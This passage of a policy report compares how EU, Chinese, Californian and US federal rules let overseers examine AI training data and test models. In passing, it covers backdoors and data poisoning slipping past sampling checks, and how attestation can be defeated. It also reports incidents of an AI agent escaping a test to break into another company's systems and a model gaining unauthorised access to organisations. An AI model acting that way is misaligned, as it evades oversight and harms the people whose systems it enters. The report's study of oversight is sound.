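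It is also hard to rule out that the developer started from an undeclared model's weights, in which case everything that model had learned may carry over. Deriving the starting weights from a hash is meant to prevent this, but it can work only if the transcript covers the entire run. A proof that starts from an existing model does not show how that model was trained.

The earlier model may also have written some of the training data. An attestation can show that a declared model generated a particular text, since Chantasantitam and colleagues' system covers a model's answers as well as its training. But no attestation can show that people wrote the rest. Through subliminal learning, a model could become misaligned by training on lists of numbers that a misaligned model generated. If the developer ran that training in protected hardware and published the correct hash, every check described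 here would succeed.

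## How European law orders document review, data access and model testing

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers to keep records and run tests, but European law does not require them to use cryptography or trusted hardware to prove what they trained on. The Act also lets authorities demand documents, data and access to models, in an order that depends on the kind of AI. For software that sorts job applications, an authority can demand the training data at the start and the source code only as a last resort. For a leading general-purpose model, the European Commission can demand the weights, but its right to the training data is uncertain.

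### Which duties apply, and when

The Act counts a system as high-risk if it serves certain sensitive purposes or is a safety component of certain regulated products. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which the Commission's AI Office enforces.

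The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

| Date | What starts to apply |
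|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
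| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

Other high-risk systems are exempt if they are on the market before the duties start to apply to them, until the developer significantly changes the design. One unit on the market is enough, so a developer that lawfully sells a single copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the new requirements. So far, then, no authority has had to apply the rules on high-risk systems described below.

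### Data, documentation and accuracy

*Article 10* (European Commission) covers the data used to train a high-risk system, validate it during development and test it at the end. All three datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. They must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. The developer has to keep track of where the data came from and how staff labelled and cleaned them, look for biases and gaps, and take measures against any biases found. Because the article covers test data, it regulates part of the evaluation as well as the training.

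Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. The makers of the American health-care algorithm would have had to write down that they used spending to measure the need for care, and a reviewer could then have questioned that assumption.

Before release, the developer must also write technical documentation that shows how the system meets the requirements. Under Annex IV of the Act, this includes datasheets describing where the training data came from and how they were selected, labelled and cleaned. It also includes the test procedures, the measures of accuracy, and dated and signed test reports. An examiner can therefore compare the evidence about the data with the test results in one file. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, use a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept.

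Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life but sets no figures. The developer chooses the measures and states the results in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires the developer to set its metrics and thresholds before testing. Robustness includes coping with errors and faults, and cybersecurity includes resisting attempts to poison the training data.

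These duties depend on each other, even though they appear in separate articles. The health-care algorithm could have received a favourable report under Article 15 because it predicted cost accurately. A reader would have needed the assumption stated under Article 10 to see that the test measured the wrong thing. Poisoning is a problem under both articles, because a developer can document sensible precautions against a planted backdoor but can hardly show that they worked.

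Many high-risk systems will be built on a general-purpose model from another company. A firm that adapts such a model to sort CVs holds its own fine-tuning and test data, but not the pre-training corpus. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the firm needs to comply, and the Omnibus adds fines for breaches. Such an agreement seems unlikely to give the firm the pre-training corpus. The authority can demand datasets from the firm, but it probably cannot get the corpus that way.

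### Using sensitive data to find bias

A tester usually needs to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether a hiring tool treats ethnic groups differently. European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and political opinions, so protecting people's data conflicts with testing systems for discrimination against them.

The Act originally resolved this with an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus moved the exception into a new Article 4a and widened it. It now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems and models, where bias is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The wider permission creates no duty to look for bias, so a chatbot's developer may use data on ethnicity to test it for racial bias, but the article does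 not require the test.

All of the following conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The developer limits reuse, protects the data with up-to-date security and replaces names with codes or takes similar measures.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
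- Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

The European Data Protection Board's opinion on anonymity also calls for both documents and tests. In January 2026, the Board and the EU's own data protection supervisor commented jointly on the proposal. According to the National Law Review, they wanted such processing to remain limited to what is strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards. The final text keeps the strict necessity requirement.

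How much data is necessary is partly a statistical question. Suppose that a hiring tool shortlists a share p of applicants, about the same in two groups, and that the tester has n applicants from each. The 95% margin of error on the measured difference between the groups is about

margin ≈ 1.96 × √( 2p(1 − p) / n )

If the tool shortlists 20% of applicants, a test with 400 people from each group has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, too wide to establish a gap of three points. Reducing the margin to two points takes about 3,000 people from each group. A developer that collects too little sensitive data may miss bias, so data protection authorities should ask how small a gap the test needs to detect before they judge the amount of data excessive.

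Two of the conditions also make the test harder to check. Read literally, the rule against access by other parties would prevent a developer from giving the data to an independent auditor, so outsiders would have to trust the developer's own test. Because the data must be deleted, nobody can repeat the test later, although a developer that updates the system may need to. The AI Office can order companies under its supervision to keep data it needs to assess compliance, but the Act does not specify how such an order fits with the duty to delete.

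### The order of access for high-risk systems

National market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale, will enforce most of the high-risk rules. *Article 74* (European Commission) requires developers to give them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing datasets, as far as their task requires. Access can be remote, with security safeguards. Outsiders usually get only written descriptions of the data, but an authority with this access could draw its own random sample or run its own searches.

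An authority can get access to source code only after it has exhausted testing, auditing and checks based on the developer's data and documents, or found them insufficient. It must also make a reasoned request and show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements. These conditions partly match what Google lobbied for in 2021.

Putting code last is reasonable for systems that learn from data, because training code reveals little about what a model learned. The weights are more useful to a tester, but the rule on source code does not mention them. An authority that wants the weights would probably have to argue that its general powers over products cover them.

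This order does not prevent an authority from testing a system straight away. Under general product law, it can obtain a product, even under a cover identity, and reverse-engineer it for evidence. Article 74 allows it to do so remotely. An authority could therefore open an account with a CV-sorting service, submit invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and ask for the training data if the results differed.

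Article 77 sets a different route for bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as a national equality body. Since the Omnibus, they request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the developer or user of the system if necessary. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has breached fundamental-rights law, the body can ask the authority to organise technical testing. An equality body with a complaint about a hiring tool now depends on another authority for both documents and test results under the Act. The European Parliament and Council explain that these bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to question companies directly.

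Under Annex VII, outside assessors called notified bodies examine some systems before release. They get the documents and, where relevant, full access to the datasets. They can demand more evidence or further tests from the developer, and must run suitable tests themselves if the developer's are unsatisfactory. They get access to the trained model, including its parameters, only after exhausting all other reasonable means of checking the system. If the training data fail the requirements, the developer must retrain the system before applying again.

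| Overseer | Starting point | Testing | Access to the model or its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Documents and datasets | Available from the start | Source code, if necessary and if other checks are exhausted or insufficient |
| Fundamental-rights body | Documents, through the authority | On request, if the documents are insufficient | None of its own |
| Notified body | Documents and datasets | By the developer, or by the body if those tests are unsatisfactory | Trained model and parameters, after all other reasonable means |

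The assessor's powers have limited effect because few systems need an assessor. Among the listed sensitive uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may require one. Makers of regulated products can sometimes avoid one by following approved technical standards that cover all the requirements. The developer of a CV-sorting tool checks its own data, runs its own tests and declares that the system complies, so an outsider may see the evidence only after something has gone wrong.

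### Duties for general-purpose models

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office. The template covers public datasets, licensed data, web crawling, user data and synthetic data. For crawled pages, larger developers must name the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content collected, but they do not have to list individual works. No equivalent of Article 10 applies to general-purpose models, so the Act does not require their training data to be representative or free of errors.

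The developer must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and keep technical documentation, which it gives to the AI Office on request. This documentation is more informative than the public summary and covers the type and provenance of the data, the number of data points, how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered them, and test results. Developers of freely licensed open models do not have to keep this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

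Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that line. Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack.

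The AI Act places light duties on developers regarding data and heavier ones regarding testing, though the testing duties apply to only a few models. This suits the Act's focus on dangerous abilities, which testing can demonstrate more directly than a dataset can. It is less suited to problems that begin in the data. For example, a developer could comply with every disclosure rule and outsiders might still be unable to tell whether it had filtered weapons-related material.

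### When the AI Office can test a model

The AI Office has two main powers to gather evidence about general-purpose models. *Article 91* (European Commission) lets the Commission request the developer's documentation, or any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. *Article 92* (European Commission) lets the Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives.

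To check whether a developer has complied with the Act, the Office must start with documents. It may evaluate the model for this purpose only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. For example, if it suspects that a developer skipped its adversarial testing, it has to ask for the test reports before testing the model.

The Office can evaluate a model for systemic risk without first reviewing the developer's documents. It may do so after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, but it doesn't need one. If it learns that a model might be able to take over company networks, for example, it can request access immediately. This makes sense because documents can't settle what a model can do, though they are usually the best evidence of whether the developer followed a procedure. Investigating systemic risk can easily overlap with checking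 compliance, because assessing systemic risk is itself one of the developer's duties.

Article 92 mentions access through an interface, source code and "further appropriate technical means". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), adopted on 20 July, gives more detail. Under its Article 2, access may include the model's weights, the developer's internal access, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. It may also include every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and the list is not exhaustive.

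Several of these rules address known weaknesses of outside testing. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for the service, so a developer can't frustrate the test by slowing the model down. Developers must remove technical and other constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. They may also have to switch off logging of the Commission's activity, which makes it harder for them to learn the test questions. On paper, these rules give the Commission far more than outside evaluators have usually had.

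The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. When judging their independence, it must consider their contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. This guards against conflicts of interest but could narrow the choice of experts, since evaluators such as Apollo Research have often gained their experience by working with developers. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures based on preliminary evidence of a breach, including keeping a model off the market.

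### Whether the Office can demand the training data

The implementing regulation does not mention training datasets in its list of what access may include, but the list is open-ended and does not exclude them. Some employees can open the training corpus, so the Commission could argue that employee-level access extends to it. Developers must also provide all the elements of the model needed for the evaluation.

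A developer could reply, however, that Article 92 concerns access to the model, and that a dataset is not part of a model. The same Act expressly gives national authorities full access to the training, validation and testing datasets of high-risk systems, so its drafters could have given the AI Office the same right over general-purpose models if they had wanted to. The developer's reading seems more natural, although no court has ruled on it.

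Article 91 is probably the better route. Its phrase "any additional information" is broad enough to cover detailed questions about the data. The Office could ask which hazards a filter covered, how many documents it removed, or how many pages came from a particular website. It might also ask for a list of files or for samples. A developer that lies risks a fine, which gives the answers more weight than a voluntary statement.

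The developer's own machines and staff would produce the answers, so the Office would need to check them. It could test some against the model, for example by trying to extract a book the developer claims to have excluded, but such tests could not confirm that a list of sources was complete. To draw its own random sample, the Office would need the dataset. A developer could object that a dataset is more than "information" or that the request goes beyond what the Office needs to assess compliance.

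The Omnibus may have created another route to access. It makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the Office can carry out inspections, examine and copy "books, data and other material", question staff, seal premises, and order a company to retain data and documents. Daily penalties can reach 5% of a company's average daily income or worldwide turnover.

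These inspection powers, however, serve the rules on AI systems, which are separate from the rules on general-purpose models. Information from an inspection can be used only for the purposes of the Act, which could be read to include both sets of rules. On-site inspections also cover only premises in the EU, and an American developer may keep its training data elsewhere. No one has yet tested whether the Office could inspect a chatbot to examine the data behind its model.

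### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler's firm represents such developers in the EU.

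Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the questions to Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. The Commission sent these questions to only some developers of the most advanced models because it was already in close contact with others.

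The Commission sent questions about training data to a larger group of more than 30 companies, asking how they comply with European copyright rules. It contacted developers that had not published the training-content summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv notes that many had so far provided only a sketchy summary or none. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine for failing to answer. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 3% of annual turnover.

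The security questions followed several incidents over the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links them to the OpenAI agent that escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, and to an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One possible difficulty is that the Act applies to developers placing general-purpose models on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, and a model that misbehaves in a test before release may not yet be on that market.

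The Commission has taken a firmer line in public. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying in September that "The AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The first claim is overstated, since most duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 or later. The Commission also declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU, although that could affect whether the Act applies.

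Press reports do not describe the companies' answers. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in the autumn. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as OpenAI had found with GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning. As reported, all these requests sought information, not access to a model or a dataset.

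### Capacity and the developers' own definitions

Asking for information first follows the order the Act sets for questions of compliance. It also suits an office with limited staff, since reading a developer's test report takes much less work than repeating the test. Critics worry that the Office will be unable to go beyond requesting information. Uuk reports on an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for example about computing use and evaluation results.

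The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but this is subject to the normal budget procedure, so the funding is not guaranteed. Its preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. Until the Office has carried out an evaluation under Article 92, nobody can say how well it could use the access that the implementing regulation allows.

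Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office enforces the AI Act against definitions that developers largely write themselves. More staff would not solve this problem. Developers meet many of their duties through a voluntary code of practice, which lists the steps they must report on but leaves them much discretion over what is relevant and how to describe it. For example, OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes in some capability tests. This treats the model as able to do what it refused to do, so the tests are more likely to overstate a dangerous ability than to miss one. Martino Lena finds the choice defensible but objects that the system card does not present it as a judgement about which error is worse.

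The criticism is fair, although the code has less legal force than Martino Lena suggests. She says that signing it creates a presumption of compliance, but under the Omnibus such codes do not grant a presumption of conformity. Developers can rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance, though the Office can still find that they have broken the law.

She proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points in a model's development where such judgements arise. Developers would explain what they decided at each point, and the Office could compare their explanations. Her examples come from testing and release, but the list would be at least as useful for training data. A developer that reports filtering its data "for safety" would have to state which hazards it meant and how much harmless material it was willing to lose. The Office would still need the filtering records or the data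 to confirm that the developer had applied the filter it described.

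## How China and the United States regulate data and test models

Chinese standards leave developers less room to write their own definitions than European law does. They list 31 kinds of risk and give sample sizes and pass marks for checking both a chatbot's training data and its answers. In the United States, separate state laws cover training data and the safety of advanced models, and a developer can comply with one without doing anything about the other. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews data and test results together, but only for medical products.

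### China's checks on the corpus and the answers

Under rules from 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must file its service with the authorities if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, explained how to assess such a service in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260, 2024). A national standard followed, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect in November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it, so some companies helped write the tests for their own products.

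Before collecting data from any source, such as a website, a supplier or an open dataset, the provider (the company that offers the service) checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy information", the provider must not use the source. After collecting the data, it samples them again with the same limit and then filters what remains. The listed risks include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, several kinds of discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy.

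An assessor then checks the filtered corpus and the model's answers:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, scanned with keywords and classifiers | 10% of the data of each type | 98% free of the listed risks |
| Answers to questions that invite risky content | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of the listed risks |
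| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The 2024 document has the same pass marks, but it calls for one sample of 4,000 from the whole corpus instead of a sample for each type of data. The 2025 standard also moves most of the figures into an annex of reference methods. Its main text keeps only the 5% limit on sources and the 90% mark for answers.

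A model can't pass both refusal tests by refusing everything, because one of them uses questions it should answer. These questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and heroes, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 questions on each. Providers should update all the question banks at least once a month, which makes it harder for a model to pass by memorising old questions.

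### What a pass allows

These pass marks allow a lot of bad material. A sample of 4,000 items can contain 160 bad ones and still pass, and the same share of a billion-document corpus would be 40 million. The sample is even less useful against a planted backdoor, because it has only about a 0.1% chance of including any of 250 poisoned documents in a corpus that size. The automated scan would cover 100 million documents, including about 25 of the poisoned ones. But even if the classifier recognised all 25, the corpus would pass, because the scan can flag up to two million documents without failing it.

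The tests of answers have a similar weakness, because the pass mark applies to the average over all the risks. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on each of the political and discrimination risks, so a model that gave unacceptable answers to every question on three of these risks could still score about 92.5%. Likewise, a bank of 500 questions that the model should refuse may have only 20 on terrorism. A model that answered all 20 and refused the rest would pass with a refusal rate of 96%.

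Under the standard, providers should use classifiers both to filter the training data and to judge the model's answers, so some material can get past both checks. If a classifier doesn't recognise a coded insult, it can let the insult into the training data and may then approve an answer that repeats it. People also read samples at both stages, which helps, but they work from the same list of risks.

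The data checks cover some questions that testing a model's answers could not settle. The assessor samples at least 10% of the open datasets and checks their licences, and does the same for the contracts behind purchased data. For data the provider collected itself, the assessor looks for collection records on at least 1,000 items and checks 100 for material whose owner had forbidden collection. The standard allows no failures here, so one missing record means the provider does not comply.

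The rule on personal information is just as strict. An assessor samples at least 4,000 items from all the training data, and the provider needs consent or another legal basis for any personal information in them. A random sample of 4,000 web pages would almost certainly include somebody's name, so it's hard to see how a provider that trains on the open web could honestly pass unless the authorities interpret the other legal grounds generously.

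A companion standard, *GB/T 45652-2025* (2025), covers the security of pre-training and fine-tuning data. It builds on China's existing standards for personal information and for processing data on networks. Another, GB/T 45674, covers data annotation, or labelling examples. The main standard already requires labellers and reviewers to be different people, and at least one reviewer must approve every example used to make the model safer.

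### Who runs the Chinese tests, and what critics say

According to TC260, the provider can carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. The assessment report gives a result for every provision, with supporting evidence, and the provider submits it when filing the service. If the assessment is done in-house, the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for its legal part must sign the report. A provider that misses some requirements can report that it meets them "partially" and explain how it plans to meet the rest.

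The authorities therefore start with a report about the data rather than the corpus itself. They can ask for more during an inspection, when the 2023 rules require providers to explain the source, size and type of their training data and to give the necessary technical and data support. If an assessor finds bad answers, the standard does not call for searching the corpus for the cause. If monitoring finds a safety problem in a running service, the standard's remedy is further training, such as targeted fine-tuning, which leaves the original data unchanged.

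One criticism is that a high score reflects both safety and political conformity. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated both documents. In its note on the 2024 version, CSET distinguishes widely recognised risks, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information, from rules on discussing China's political system and history, which are specific to the country's tightly censored internet. A model could therefore lose marks for accurately describing a banned subject.

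The list of risks also omits much of what Western evaluators test. TC260 tells providers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help create biological weapons. But none of the numerical tests measures these abilities, so a model could pass every test in the table and still be able to take over a company's network.

The other criticism is that compliance may exist mainly on paper. In its note on the 2025 standard, CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies release new models. The assessment methods partly support this worry. For example, providers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors, but the assessor only has to confirm that they have a method for doing so and records of using it.

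### California's training-data law in court

California's AB 2013 covers training data but does not require tests. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI have had to post a summary of their training data before releasing a system or a substantial update to Californians. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) explains that the law applies to systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and has no exemption for small companies. The law exempts some systems for security, aviation and national defence.

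The summary must cover 12 topics. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, and any copyrighted or personal material. The developer must also say whether it bought or licensed the data, how it cleaned the data, when it collected them and whether it used synthetic data. Developers may give estimates for datasets that keep changing. An illustrator who suspects that a model was trained on their drawings might at least find a dataset and a collection period to investigate.

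The law sets no penalties of its own. A legislative analysis identified California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcement, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor the summaries. It is unclear how much detail the state can demand, which has become a central question in a lawsuit.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on 29 December 2025. Its complaint, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argues that California is forcing it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property without compensation. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted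 to that purpose.

In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. xAI did establish its right to sue because, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, California had declined to rule out enforcing the law against the company, which made the threat credible. But the judge found the property claim too abstract because xAI had not shown that the information it would disclose qualified as trade secrets. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which the state can regulate more easily, and so applied a less demanding test to the free-speech claim.

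As Loring (2026) points out, the judge decided only that xAI had not met the high standard for emergency relief, not that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard arguments on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November. The duty to publish remains in force during the appeal, and xAI has posted a summary that names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material.

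California told the appeals court that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The state says the summaries help people compare systems and judge where their biases might come from. It also says that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. A group of 28 scholars and civil-society organisations supports the state in Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). xAI replies that rivals could learn which data to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

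California's arguments are hard to reconcile. A summary that says only "public internet data" reveals no secrets but explains very little about a model's biases. More detail would make the summary more useful but would also strengthen xAI's objection. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. If the court limits the law to requiring very general statements, California may keep the law but learn little from the summaries.

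### State laws on advanced models

California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law defines these models partly by the computing power used to train them and describes them as trained on a broad dataset, but it does not require developers to disclose that dataset or let anyone inspect it.

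New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to have frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. The main duties in both laws concern frameworks, incidents and audits, not the contents of a training corpus.

These laws could still apply to training data through developers' frameworks. If a developer's framework says that it filters weapons research out of its training data, the developer has to do so. An auditor checking this would need the filtering records, and perhaps a sample of the data. If the developer relies on refusals and monitoring instead, the auditor would not have this reason to ask about data, so the developer's choice of safeguards could determine what the audit covers.

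Critical incidents under SB 53 include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) objects that laws of this kind put only the model "on trial". Singhal argues that a model's judgement comes from the people who produced its data, ranked its answers, wrote its principles and set its safety thresholds. A flaw in the data, rankings, principles or thresholds can affect every copy of the model at once.

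The argument is persuasive about what an investigator should examine. If a model deceives its developer, an incident report that describes only the deception does not help anyone decide whether to discard a dataset. Assigning responsibility to everyone behind the data is less practical. Methods for tracing behaviour to training examples are still weak, and most people who wrote the text in a web corpus did not know anyone would train on it. The developer chose the data and could have tested the result, so it remains the obvious party to question.

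### One application for medical devices

The FDA considers data and testing together when it regulates medical devices. Manufacturers usually need its permission before they sell AI software such as a program that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on applications for AI-enabled devices. It recommends that manufacturers describe how they collected, cleaned and labelled their data, and how they kept the training data separate from the final test data. It also recommends that the same application include the test results, with separate figures for relevant groups of patients.

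When an application includes both a description of the training data and the test results, a reviewer can use each to check the other. Suppose software for detecting skin cancer performs worse on dark skin. The reviewer can check how many images of dark skin the manufacturer trained it on and ask for more. If the test results look unusually good, the reviewer can check whether the test images came from the same hospitals as the training images. If they did, the software may do worse elsewhere, and the reviewer can ask for a test at other hospitals. The application usually doesn't include the whole training dataset, so the reviewer still depends on the manufacturer's records.

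Under guidance the FDA finalized in December 2024, a manufacturer can also ask the agency to approve a plan for future updates along with the device. The plan sets out how the manufacturer will manage the data for retraining and which tests the updated software must pass. If the manufacturer keeps to the plan, it doesn't need a new application for each update.

None of this guidance is binding, and the January 2025 document was a draft for public comment. The approach also depends on the device having a definite purpose. A reviewer can list the kinds of patients a stroke detector's data should represent, but nobody can make a similar list for a general-purpose chatbot.

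### Bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, three major bills would create federal oversight of the most advanced models, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and would give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California's data summaries could continue alongside federal tests.

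The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations to verify the companies' work.

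Hashim and colleagues describe these testing powers but no right to inspect training data. Evaluators working inside a company would be well placed to ask for filtering records or a sample of the corpus, but the company could refuse unless the law entitled them to see these. The SAFE AI Act might reach the data indirectly, by letting the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, require companies to limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Training data are such an input, but the provision addresses how fast AI abilities grow, and computing power would be the more obvious input to limit.

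An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, lists training data, code and weights among the materials the government could request for its evaluations. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. A year later they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

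Any of these laws would take time to have an effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The White House is moving faster on audits. Its AI task force, the SI Force, has told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

### Moving from a test result to the data

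The regimes differ most in what an overseer can do after finding a fault. If a test showed a chatbot giving usable instructions for making a nerve agent, the EU's AI Office could ask the developer which chemistry papers its filter removed. Chinese authorities could ask the provider to explain its data, although the standard itself suggests fine-tuning as the remedy. In California, the developer might have to report a serious enough case as an incident, but AB 2013 would not require it to add anything to its data summary.

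| Regime | Who sees the data | Who tests the model | Can one finding trigger the other inquiry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | National authorities, with full access to the datasets | The developer; authorities can also test | Yes, in either direction, but source code comes last |
| EU, general-purpose models | The public sees a summary; the AI Office sees documentation, and its right to the datasets is uncertain | The developer, if the model poses systemic risk; the AI Office can also test | Yes; insufficient documents can lead to a test, and a test can lead to questions about data |
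| China | The provider or its assessor; authorities can ask for explanations and support | The provider or its assessor | Not automatically; one assessment covers both |
| California, New York and Illinois | The public, through California's summaries | Mainly the developer; Illinois adds outside audits from 2028 | No general link; an audit may reach data if the framework relies on filtering |
| FDA, medical devices | Reviewers, mainly through the manufacturer's description | The manufacturer | Yes, within one review |
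| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills | No clear right of access | Government evaluators under SAFE AI; independent organisations under the other two | Unsettled |

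## Proposals for combining data oversight with model evaluation

Few of these laws specify when a test result should prompt an overseer to examine the training data, or when a fact about the data should prompt a test. Researchers have proposed several ways to connect testing with data review, but they disagree about what should trigger an inquiry, how early it should begin, and how much of the data an outsider should see.

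### Small models trained on potent data

Many rules for advanced AI apply only to models above a certain size. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training takes more than 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10^26. In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue that such thresholds miss small models trained on potent data. They want regulators to assess a model and its data together.

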